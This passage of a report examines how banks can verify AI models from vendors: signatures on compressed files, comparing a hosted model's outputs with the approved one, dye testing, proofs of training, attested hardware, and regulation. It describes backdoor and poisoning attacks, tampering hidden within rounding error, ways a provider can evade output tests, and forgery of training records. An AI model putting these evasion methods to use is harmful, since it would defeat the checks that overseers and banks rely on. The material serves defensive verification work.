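### Whether a compressed model comes from the signed original

The developer's signature does not cover a copy that someone else has compressed. Whoever compressed the model can sign the result, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest person could also put a valid signature on a backdoored copy.

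A bank could check a compressed copy of a model by making its own from the original and comparing the two files. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories with GGUF files and found that none published all the information needed to do this. For 148 of them, the original weights and any data used to guide the compression were available, but none of the 148 recorded the full details of the computer and software that did the compression.

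Those details matter because computers can round the same calculation differently. When calculating *a* × *b* + *c*, some programs round once at the end, while others also round after the multiplication. This tiny difference can make the compression program choose a different scale for a block of weights, which changes the numbers it stores. Liu and Tsai found that one compiler setting made their two test machines produce identical files. The setting raised perplexity only from 10.744 to 10.750 in the model they checked.

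The study's result of zero out of 198 measures poor record-keeping, not how many files are impossible to rebuild. In a test of eight files from four repositories, the published instructions alone were enough to rebuild one. Copying the exact compression type of each part of the model from the published file and using the right compiler setting made it possible to rebuild seven of the eight on one common type of processor and five on another.

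A bank that accepts a nearly matching copy of a model may be accepting one that has been tampered with. Liu and Tsai found that random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass for ordinary rounding differences, and that a targeted edit also evaded their statistical check. The backdoor that Fogel and colleagues put into Qwen3.8-Flash-Next changed only 0.019% of its weights.

An exact match shows that the compressed file came from the stated original, but not that the original was safe. It would not reveal whether an attacker had set the original weights so that even untampered compression would produce a harmful model.

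### Component lists and documentation

An AI bill of materials can list the base model, datasets and software a vendor used. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, began as ways to list the components of ordinary software and have started to add fields for AI. If researchers discovered a backdoor in a base model, a bank with such lists could search them for affected products. It could also check whether two of its vendors relied on the same base model.

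A component list is only as reliable as the vendor's knowledge and honesty. The vendor might not know what the developer of its base model used. If the vendor lists "client payments, 2021–2025" with a hash of the data, an investigator could later use the hash to confirm that the vendor had kept the same records, but the bank could not use it to find false labels.

Public information is often too thin to fill in these lists. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automated tool to create lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The lists scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness, but every list received 20 points, before penalties, for basic entries such as a serial number. Only 39% contained any information about datasets, and the share with usable data documentation is probably lower,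 since a dataset's name alone would count.

Some of the gaps may come from the tool. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe. The study also doesn't show how many suppliers publish component lists, because the researchers created all the lists themselves.

Developers more often describe their models in a model card, a page written for people to read. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 498 of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face had one in January 2026, but the quality varied widely. To judge the risk of poisoning, a bank would want to know who supplied each dataset, who labelled it, how the developer filtered it and who could edit it afterwards, but a model card can omit all of this.

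### File formats and scanning

A bank can avoid some malicious code by accepting weights only in a restricted format such as safetensors. A safetensors file contains numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so opening one does not run commands, whereas opening a pickle file can. The bank should also refuse to run Python code that comes with a model. These rules would have stopped the broken pickle files and the Qwen2 look-alikes found on Hugging Face, but they would not stop a backdoor in the weights.

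It is unclear how many models use safetensors. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 6.6% of models released with weights use it. This looks too low, because Erfan and colleagues name safetensors among the categories that dominate the site.

Scanners search a repository's files for suspicious patterns. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) tested a set of YARA rules, which describe sequences of bytes or text to look for. On Hugging Face, 2,562 repositories (7%) matched at least one rule, but 83% of the matches were to a rule that identifies a 3D graphics format. Most of the rest concerned virtual machines, not known malware. A bank using these rules would have to review many matches that were probably harmless, and could still miss malicious code that the rules don't cover.

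### Comparing a hosted model with the approved one

A bank that uses a model over a network has no file to check. Its provider might serve a compressed, fine-tuned or entirely different model without announcing it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, showed how to look for such a change using only the model's answers:

1. Choose some prompts and collect several answers to each from a trusted copy of the approved model.
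2. Collect the same number of answers from the provider, using the same settings.
3. Measure the difference between the two sets.
4. Shuffle the answers between the sets many times and measure again, to see how large a difference chance can produce.

For step 3, let *k*(*y*, *y*′) be the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. If *P* stands for the trusted copy and *Q* for the provider's model, the difference is

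MMD = E[*k*(*P*, *P*′)] + E[*k*(*Q*, *Q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*P*, *Q*)],

where E means the average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. Statisticians call this the maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, two from the provider also match at 12, and one from each matches at 9. The difference is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If only three of 1,000 shuffles give a value of 6 or more, the models are very probably different.

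Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, their test detected compression or watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text) in a median of 77% of trials. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning used computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

The researchers then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. Compression or a software error could explain the differences, so the result does not suggest that anyone had tampered with the 11 models. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, a provider whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

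The test is likely to reveal a backdoor only if the attacker's fine-tuning also changed ordinary answers. It also requires a trusted copy of the model for comparison. For a proprietary model, the bank can only compare later answers with those it saved when it approved the model.

A provider can make the test much less effective by using the substitute model for only some of its answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that when a compressed model supplied 20% of the answers, the test detected it about 5% of the time, no more often than it would raise a false alarm. This is because the MMD is proportional to the square of the substitute's share of the answers, so at a 20% share it is only 4% of its full value. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so a bank should use prompts that look like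 its normal work.

On smaller models, Cai and colleagues detected compression less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from the compressed model. That is far below the median detection rate Gao and colleagues reported, although both teams used 25 Wikipedia prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens. Before relying on a pass, a bank should compress its own trusted copy of the model and measure how often the test detects the change.

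Token probabilities contain more information than text alone. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu et al. that ranks a provider's answer against about 100 answers from a trusted copy, using that copy's probabilities. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. A bank could compare probabilities directly if the provider returned them, but Cai and colleagues report that Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock did not in March 2025. The probabilities also vary slightly between computers.

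Secure hardware offers stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that can sign a statement of which code and weights it loaded. Cai and colleagues found that using one reduced a Llama model's throughput by 15% with one request at a time, but by only 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. The bank would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and know the correct hash of the approved weights.

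### Whether one model derives from another

The same measure might help a bank guess which base model a vendor used. Gao and colleagues compared 13 language models and found that models from the same family usually gave more similar answers than models of the same size from different families. If a vendor's model gives answers much like Llama's, it might therefore derive from Llama.

This is only a clue, because similar training data could make unrelated models resemble each other, and some versions of OpenAI's GPT models were far apart despite their shared name. Gao and colleagues did not test whether their measure could identify the base model of a heavily fine-tuned product. A bank that has the weights of both the product and its suspected base model can compare them directly. This should give much better evidence, because ordinary fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to their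 original values.

### Dye testing

A bank may also want to know whether a vendor trains on its customers' queries. If the vendor does, the bank's information could leak to other users, and another customer could poison the model through its own queries.

Wang, Sun and Zhai (2024), one of whom worked at Visa, describe in *Dye4AI* a way to check whether a vendor has trained its model on users' conversations. The tester hashes identifying details, such as a customer name and date, and splits the result into a sequence of shorter numbers. During a conversation, the tester gives the model the opening numbers, asks it to guess what comes next and corrects it until it can repeat the sequence. Later, the tester starts a new conversation with the same opening numbers. The model should be able to continue the sequence only if the vendor trained it on the earlier conversation.

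If each number has four hexadecimal digits, there are 65,536 possibilities, so a random guess has about a 0.0015% chance of being right. After 1,000 random guesses, the chance of a match is about 1.5%. A match is therefore strong evidence that the vendor used the conversation.

Wang and colleagues tested six open models with 3 to 13 billion weights. In the largest, they could recover markers inserted only twice. But they did the fine-tuning themselves, whereas a real vendor might filter out strange sequences of numbers, or mix the bank's conversations with so many others that the model did not memorise the markers. Failing to recover a marker is therefore weak evidence that the vendor does not train on queries. The method also requires a model that writes text, so it would not work on a fraud model that returns only a score.

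### How many suppliers sign their models

No reliable figure exists for the share of published models that were signed in 2026. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%. A signed commit identifies who made a change to a repository, but it is not a signature on the complete model. Outsiders also had difficulty checking these signatures because Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, according to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024).

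Some large suppliers now sign their models. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and IBM signs its Granite models. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Google's model repository, Kaggle, that signs models automatically when developers upload them. This would make signing much easier, but it would not reveal tampering before the upload.

Buyers benefit from signatures only if they check them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking is still a manual step when servers download models, although Red Hat distributes a tool that can check a signature before a model starts.

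Some current efforts would record more of a model's history. Liu and Tsai describe a draft internet standard that would include hashes of the original weights, the compressed file and the compression program, but it is an individual proposal that no standards body has adopted. Maruseac and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenSSF was working with another industry group to add training data sources to signed manifests. A signature would make it harder for anyone other than the supplier to alter that information, but the bank would still have to take the supplier's word that it was true.

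| Check | Question answered | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on every file | Did the expected supplier release exactly these files? | Did someone corrupt the model before the supplier signed it? |
| Exact rebuild of a compressed model | Does this file come from the stated original? | Does the original contain a backdoor? |
| AI bill of materials | Which components does the supplier say it used? | Is the list complete, and are the components safe? |
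| Dataset documentation | Where does the supplier say the data came from? | Did someone alter the records or labels? |
| Restricted file format | Can opening the weights run hidden commands? | Do the weights contain a backdoor? |
| Repository scan | Do the files match known suspicious patterns? | Do they contain new malicious code or a backdoor? |
| Comparison of outputs | Do the provider's answers differ measurably from the approved model's? | Does the model behave differently with a trigger, or outside the test? |
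| Trusted execution environment | Which code and weights did the server load? | Were the approved weights safe? |
| Distance between models | Which known models give similar answers? | Does one model actually derive from the other? |
| Dye testing | If a marker returns, did the vendor train on the bank's queries? | If no marker returns, did the vendor train on them anyway? |

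## Proving how a model was trained without disclosing the data

Even with a signed list of components, the bank relies on the vendor's word about the training data. The bank wants evidence that the stated training procedure and data produced the model, and that the data was clean. The vendor may be willing to provide this evidence, but not to show the bank the data.

### Why vendors keep training data secret

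A fraud-detection vendor may not want to share its pooled payment records because it regards them as its main advantage over competitors. The bank can reply that it needs only certain facts about the records, not a copy. Privacy is a harder objection to dismiss, because the records describe other banks' customers. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *zkLLMPoT* that trained models can also memorise and leak sensitive examples, so a vendor may withhold the weights too. But privacy is no reason to stop each client bank from checking the records it supplied itself.

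Licences can also prevent disclosure, since a data broker may forbid the vendor to share the broker's data. The bank can ask the vendor to name the broker and to negotiate a right of inspection when it renews the licence. The vendor may also fear legal claims if the data includes records it had no right to use. That is a reason for the bank to look more closely, because a lawsuit could force the vendor to withdraw a model the bank depends on.

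### Recorded training that a verifier partly repeats

A vendor can keep a record of training and let somebody else repeat parts of it. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed this mainly so that developers could prove they had trained a model themselves and not stolen it. It works as follows:

1. During training, the vendor saves the weights at regular intervals. It also records the settings, which examples it used at each step and a hash of those examples.
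2. The vendor encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it.
3. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random. If the vendor started from somebody else's model, that model needs a record of its own.
4. The verifier picks the intervals in which the weights changed most. It loads the weights from the start of each one, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next saved weights.

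A vendor that builds on a downloaded language model would have trouble with the third step, because it would need a training record from the original developer.

The vendor can keep its data private until the verifier asks for particular examples, but the verifier may still see much of it. Suppose each pass through the data takes *S* steps, and the verifier repeats *Q* intervals of *k* steps in each of *E* passes. The expected share of the data it sees is 1 − (1 − *Qk*/*S*)^*E*. For ten passes of 1,000 steps, with five ten-step intervals repeated per pass, that share is about 40%.

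Repeating the same training steps rarely gives exactly the same weights, because computers introduce small numerical differences. The verifier therefore has to accept a small error, which a forger can exploit. Suppose the starting and final weights are 5 units apart and the verifier accepts errors of up to 0.1. The forger invents 500 sets of weights along a straight line between them, each 0.01 from the last, and crafts training examples that barely change the weights. When the verifier repeats an interval, the weights hardly move, so they end up about 0.01 from the next recorded set, which is within the 0.1 limit.

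Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack, which other researchers had devised, worked only if the forger could choose how often to save the weights, so the verifier should make that choice. But they developed attacks that needed less computation and worked in more settings, and showed that a forger could influence which intervals the verifier repeated. The team, which included all seven researchers behind *Proof-of-Learning*, concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how deep learning works.

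Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, addressed a question closer to the bank's, namely which data produced a given set of weights. One of their tests relies on the fact that a model briefly memorises what it has just read. For an example *d* and weights *W*, they calculate

memorisation = (average prediction error on held-out examples) − (prediction error on *d*).

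This number should jump in the first weights the vendor saved after training on *d*. If it does not, the vendor may not have used *d* when it claimed to.

The vendor must also derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one entry in the dataset changes both, so the vendor can't easily find a second, innocent-looking dataset that fits the same training record. This should also make it harder to hide a backdoor in the random numbers used for training, as the dishonest company does in Goldwasser and colleagues' loan example.

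The new tests need about 1.3% as much computing as the original training when the verifier samples 1% of the examples. But they are poor at detecting data that the vendor used and did not declare, because the verifier can't test for memorisation of examples it has never seen. In an experiment with GPT-2, a small language model, the researchers added undeclared computer code equal to 5% of the data in one of 18 training segments. The weights moved unusually far in that segment, and repeating its training confirmed the addition. The added code was about 25 million tokens, almost 60 times as many as in the 250 poisoned documents of the earlier experiment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect small additions or inserted backdoors. It also requires the vendor to give the verifier its data, weights and code, so it doesn't resolve the conflict over secrecy.

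The system in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records every training step instead of saving the weights occasionally. At each step, it stores a short fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data, and it repeats a random 1% of steps while training continues. Training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 19% longer with the system. In tests, the system almost always detected undeclared data in the amounts that earlier research had found effective for poisoning.

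Those tests spread the additions evenly over training. If repeating a step always exposes undeclared data, the chance of catching additions made in *m* steps is 1 − 0.99^*m*. This is 92% for 250 steps but only about 10% for ten. A dishonest vendor could therefore pack its additions into a few steps, although Souly and colleagues found that this made each poisoned example less effective. The recording software also runs on the vendor's computers, and Liu and Sharma have to assume that the vendor cannot forge or alter the software's protected part.

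### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a proof of training, the statement is that a particular model came from running a known program on a particular dataset. The vendor first publishes a commitment to the dataset and another to the model. A commitment works like a hash combined with a secret random number, which fixes the contents without revealing them. The proof must then have three properties:

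- If the vendor trained the model as it claims, the bank will accept the proof.
- If the model did not come from the committed data, the vendor has almost no chance of producing a proof that the bank accepts.
- The bank learns nothing about the data or weights except that the statement is true.

To produce a proof, the vendor rewrites the calculation as a very large set of equations. The verifier tests them with random challenges, which a false result would almost certainly fail. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes one common technique that checks a sum of 2^*n* terms in *n* short rounds, so about a million terms need only 20. Checking the proof is fast, but producing it is slow because the vendor has to account for every intermediate value and use a kind of arithmetic that AI processors were not designed for.

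*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents a proof for an image-recognition network. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents one for XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program popular for fraud detection. Two of the five *ZKBoost* researchers worked at JPMorgan.

| What the vendor proves | Model | Time to produce the proof | Reported by |
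|---|---|---|---|
| One training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes | Liang and colleagues |
| One step of fine-tuning an adapter | Language models with 3–13 billion weights | 2–4 minutes | Xia and colleagues |
| All of the training | XGBoost with 100 trees and about 30,000 credit card customers | 22–38 minutes | Melissaris and colleagues |
| One pass of 2,048 tokens through a finished model | Language model with 13 billion weights | About 13 minutes | Xia and colleagues |

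Proving a fine-tuning step took about 1,000 times as long as running it. For the slowest of these models, proving 1,000 steps one after another would take almost three days on a single graphics processor. If the same ratio applied to a developer's original training run of 30 days, the proof would take about 82 years on the same hardware. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that such proofs can work even for the largest models. But the proofs of training that Xia and colleagues review cover only fine-tuning or much smaller networks.

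The proof for a single pass through the 13-billion-weight model was under 200 kilobytes, while the XGBoost proof required the vendor and verifier to exchange 61 gigabytes.

Even so, the XGBoost result is the most promising one for banks, because it covers the whole training process on real credit data. The vendor proves that the finished trees are the ones training would have produced, without proving every step of building them. To do this, it passes every record through each tree and shows that each split was the best available. The researchers had to write a version of XGBoost that calculates with a fixed number of digits, because the standard version can give slightly different results on different computers. Their version's accuracy was within 1% of the original's.

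A vendor would have to adopt that version, which also simplifies how XGBoost groups input values. The largest test used only 40,000 records and took between 53 and 93 minutes, depending on the network connection. The verifier must also take part while the vendor produces the proof, so each client bank would have to do so itself or rely on somebody who had.

These proofs can protect the data, but they reveal the training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the procedure is often a trade secret too.

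Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by instead proving a finished model's test score. The vendor commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the test examples, so it cannot adjust the model to pass. For models with 1.1 to 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took between 41 and 131 seconds. But the proof doesn't connect the model to any training data, and the auditor's examples are no more likely to contain a rare trigger than an ordinary validation sample.

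### Training on attested hardware

A trusted execution environment, the protected area of a processor that can confirm which model a server loaded, can also confirm how a vendor trained one:

1. The bank and the vendor agree on a training program, and the vendor publishes a commitment to its dataset.
2. The processor loads the program and data into encrypted memory that the machine's operator cannot read.
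3. The program checks the data against the commitment, trains the model and computes a hash of the finished weights.
4. The processor signs a statement of which program it loaded, and the program's signed output identifies the data and weights. The bank checks the signatures using the manufacturer's public key.

This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but most available environments protect only the main processor, which is often too slow for full-scale training, according to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026). The paper's system runs the heavy calculations on an unprotected graphics processor and repeats a random part of them in the protected area. Newer hardware can avoid this compromise by extending the protection to graphics processors and the connections between them, as in the system described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

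The bank has to trust the manufacturer to keep its signing keys safe and to have designed the protection without serious flaws. It also has to trust the training program or pay someone to examine it, because the hardware would confirm that the program ran even if it contained a backdoor.

The same hardware can also be used to test models. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system in which a vendor loads its model into the protected area and an auditor loads the test program and data. The system publishes a signed result, and neither party has to reveal its secrets to the other. The researchers built a prototype for Meta's Llama 3.1.

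### An auditor who sees the data

An independent auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement, inspect the data on the vendor's systems and send the bank a report that contains none of it. The auditor can also interview the staff who labelled the records and notice anomalies that no one wrote a program to detect.

The vendor has to trust the auditor to keep its secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the work on isolated computers that both sides trust, which would reduce the risk of a leak. The bank has to trust the auditor's skill and independence, especially if the vendor pays for the audit. It also needs to know that the auditor saw the data the vendor really used, so an audit works best alongside one of the technical methods. The auditor's report should include a hash of the weights, because the vendor could change the model after the audit.

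### A poisoned dataset that passes every proof

Suppose a vendor collects 10 million documents to train a language model that will read payment references. Without the vendor's knowledge, an outsider has planted 250 poisoned documents among them. The vendor commits to all 10 million and trains the model honestly.

If a vendor trains a model on data that includes 250 poisoned documents, these checks still pass because the vendor really did use that data. A verifier who repeats some of the training steps gets the recorded weights. A zero-knowledge proof that *M* = *T*(*D*) succeeds, and attested hardware correctly confirms the program and the dataset. An auditor finds that the data matches the commitment, then reads a random sample. The sample would need about 120,000 documents to have a 95% chance of including even one of the poisoned ones. Reading them at one a minute would take 2,000 hours,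 and the auditor would still have to recognise the poisoned document.

The bank therefore receives valid proofs for a model that may contain a backdoor. The proofs establish that this procedure and this data produced this model, but not that the data was clean. A dishonest vendor could exploit the same gap by poisoning the data before committing to it. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly excludes attacks in which the supplier freely chooses or forges the committed dataset, and describes this exclusion as consistent with earlier work on proofs of training.

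Proofs of procedure still rule out some attacks. If an employee edited the weights after training, the model would no longer match the proof. A commitment to the training data also preserves evidence, so if someone later discovers the trigger, investigators can search the committed data for it and trace the documents containing it to their source.

### Checks on the committed data

To address the second claim, somebody has to examine the data for signs of poisoning. Melissaris and colleagues suggest combining a proof of training with further proofs about the data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that researchers have already developed proofs that a chosen calculation ran correctly on committed data. An auditor could therefore ask the vendor to count the records with a certain feature and verify the answer without seeing the records.

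| Check | Who could run it | What it could find | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each client bank's records and labels with the committed copy | The client banks | Labels that someone changed at the vendor | Payments that a bank itself mislabelled |
| Confirm that every record came from an approved source | The vendor, with a proof that the bank verifies | Records that an employee slipped in | Poison from an approved source |
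| Search for known poisoned documents | The vendor, with a proof, or an auditor | Exact copies | New or reworded poison |
| Search for unusually common combinations of rare features | An auditor, or an agreed program on attested hardware | Simple triggers | Triggers that depend on meaning |
| Look for poisoned groups in the model's activations | An auditor with the data and weights | Large groups of similar poisoned records | A few hundred records among millions |

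Client banks are well placed to run the first check. If the vendor arranges its hashes in a tree, it can show a bank that a particular record is in the committed dataset without revealing the others. Each bank would learn whether the vendor had kept that bank's labels, but a fraud ring's undisputed payments would still pass the check because the bank had labelled them legitimate too.

Two systems offer versions of the second check. With *ZKPROV* (2025), a vendor can prove that it used a specific authenticated dataset without revealing the contents. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof fails if the vendor trains on a record that the agreed policy does not allow. If client banks signed the payments they supplied, a proof like this could exclude records that a vendor's employee had invented. It would not help with text collected from the open web, where most documents carry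 no signature from a trustworthy party.

Searching for unusual combinations is difficult because many occur for ordinary reasons. Suppose an attacker adds 500 payments with the same rare pair of merchant codes to a dataset of 10 million. If each code accounts for 0.1% of purchases and purchases are independent, about ten payments should contain the pair by chance, so 510 would stand out. But 400 merchant codes can form 160,000 ordered pairs, and many will also appear more often than chance predicts, for example because a car park is next to a theatre. The labels don't help much either. If 99.8% of payments are legitimate, 500 payments with the same pair would include only about one fraud even without an attack.

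The auditor should not announce its checks until the vendor has committed to the data. Otherwise, a dishonest vendor could design poisoned data to pass the checks.

### How much access an audit needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors also need a model's weights to search for failures more effectively, study its internal computations and fine-tune it to bring out hidden behaviour. The paper also calls for auditors to see the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results, to examine how the developer built the model and design better-targeted tests. It argues that technical, physical and legal safeguards can keep the risk of leaks low.

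*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for black-box access. Black-box tests measure how a system actually behaves, work for any type of model and avoid some of the risks of giving auditors more access. But the paper calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and does not settle when an auditor needs more, so its position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues.

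A more serious objection is that deeper access might not reveal a backdoor, since ToxScreen could not reliably find the triggers even with the weights. For a poisoned model, the training data is probably more useful than the weights because it may contain the trigger, but it is also what vendors are most reluctant to show.

Auditing practice lags behind these proposals. *Attestable Audits* reported in 2025 that audits still relied on contracts or manual processes, and that restricted model access and data privacy concerns made the results hard to verify. In Anthropic's 2025 audit exercise, some teams had the weights and training data, but the model was one that the researchers had altered for the exercise, not a commercial product that a bank might buy.

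## What supervisors expect and what contracts can secure

A vendor must show its training data to a bank or an auditor only if a law or the contract requires it. Supervisors can influence what banks ask for, but they address most of their documents to banks rather than to the vendors that hold the data.

### The US guidance on model risk

On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. They also withdrew several related documents, including 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.

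The regulators accept that a vendor may withhold code, data or methodology, but they still call for the bank or an outside party to validate the vendor's model. Good practice includes understanding the model's "development data", according to the text published by the Federal Reserve, but the vendor may be withholding that data.

The guidance does not explain how a bank can understand data it has not seen, but it offers partial substitutes. A bank can compare the model with others or study how its inputs affect its outputs. If the bank has to use a model before validation is complete, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. A bank that cannot see the training data could take the same precautions, for example by not letting a fraud score alone release a payment above $10,000.

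The regulators do not mention poisoning or tampering, and their main checks measure a model's accuracy, which rarely reveals a backdoor. Their advice on aggregate risk is more relevant, because it covers models that rely on the same data or methods. A bank following this advice might ask its fraud-detection and document-checking vendors whether their products use the same base model.

The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions such as sending payments. It clearly covers a gradient-boosted fraud model, but it is less clear whether it covers the fraud vendor's product in the earlier example. That vendor starts from a language model, which can generate text, but its product returns only a score. The regulators do not define generative AI, so a bank could argue that the guidance covers the product or that it excludes it.

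Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance on model risk, which they expect to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that examiners will therefore keep asking how banks test generative AI, although regulators have not replaced the framework they removed.

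In April the regulators promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. They had not yet done so by May, when the law firm Goodwin discussed the plan in *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026). Goodwin also reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wanted an assessment of whether existing guidance on AI was "fit for the future".

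### The OCC's framework for generative AI

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026, when it announced a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI (*Super Intelligence*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI, regardless of how capable the models are. The framework, prepared with the help of AI, has 16 components and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems (OCC, 2026).

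Unlike the April guidance, the framework names data and model poisoning as threats, according to the National Law Review. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists several relevant components. Data governance may cover lineage, meaning where data came from and how it changed. Security controls may cover the integrity of data and models. Monitoring may address "low-frequency events that could cause material harm" as well as average performance. Monitoring for rare events suits backdoors, but a bank has to recognise such an event to monitor it.

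Examiners may also treat activity outside a system's approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result seems reasonable, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). This standard could catch an AI agent that follows a hidden instruction to send customer records to a stranger, but it would not catch a backdoored fraud model that approves a fraudulent payment, because approving payments is part of the model's approved purpose.

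A bank generally remains accountable for managing the risks of its AI even when another company develops or hosts the model. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that this applies to models from a fourth party, with which the bank has no contract. In a 2024 speech, Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, said most of the responsibility for faulty AI fell on the companies using it. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024), he suggested sharing it the way cloud providers and their customers share responsibility for security. The 2026 framework does not reduce banks' responsibility in this way.

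The framework is not binding either. It mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Departing from the framework is not enough by itself to justify a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that a bank must correct, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026). But existing laws still apply. If a poisoned model dismissed money-laundering alerts, the bank could be breaking the law even though it did not know about the poisoning.

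The Conference of State Bank Supervisors published its own framework in September 2026 to give state examiners a risk-based way to assess firms' use of AI, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

Reuters reported in October 2026 that supervisors were also asking banks about Chinese-developed models. A bank can easily list the models it downloaded itself, but it may not know that a domestic vendor fine-tuned a Chinese one. The developer's country is weak evidence about tampering, since anyone can upload an altered copy of an American model. To learn about a possible backdoor, supervisors would also need to ask where the bank obtained its copy and who changed it.

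### The proposed guidance on suppliers

In September 2026, four US agencies proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on suppliers with a shorter and less prescriptive version. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the proposal omits the lists of factors to consider when negotiating contracts and monitoring suppliers. According to The Paypers, the agencies found that the old guidance had led some banks to apply heightened oversight to suppliers regardless of risk. Under the proposal, banks could spend less time on paperwork for low-risk suppliers, such as caterers, and more on fraud-detection vendors. But they would lose an official list to cite when a vendor refused a contract term.

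Under the proposal, a bank could decide that a supplier's other qualities made up for its inability to share some information. It could also accept a remaining risk if it could not practically reduce that risk or had few alternatives. Both provisions could easily apply to proprietary training data. A bank can usually make a rough estimate of the risk that a supplier will go bankrupt, but it has no comparable way to estimate the risk of a backdoor.

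The proposal also defines a higher-risk relationship as one whose disruption could cause a non-trivial violation of law or materially harm the bank's finances. A backdoored model keeps running, so a bank that read this definition literally could underrate the risk of a fraud-detection product that it could replace within a day.

The agencies extended the deadline for comments from 16 November to 16 December 2026, as Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026) reports. The final guidance would not be binding.

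### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European law places some duties directly on vendors. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, which targets training data, and model poisoning, which targets "pre-trained components". The downloaded base model in the fraud vendor's product is such a component, but the duty does not apply there because the Act does not classify fraud detection as high-risk. Credit scoring of individuals is high-risk, and a bank that builds its own credit model on somebody else's base model counts as the provider, so it has to take these measures itself. The EU has postponed the duties for credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027.

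The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of their training content. A bank could learn from the summary that a developer used a particular web crawl, but not that the crawl contained 250 poisoned pages.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. If a technology service supports a critical or important function, DORA requires the contract to give the firm and its supervisors rights of access, inspection and audit. DORA does not mention training data, so a vendor and a bank could disagree about whether an inspection covers it.

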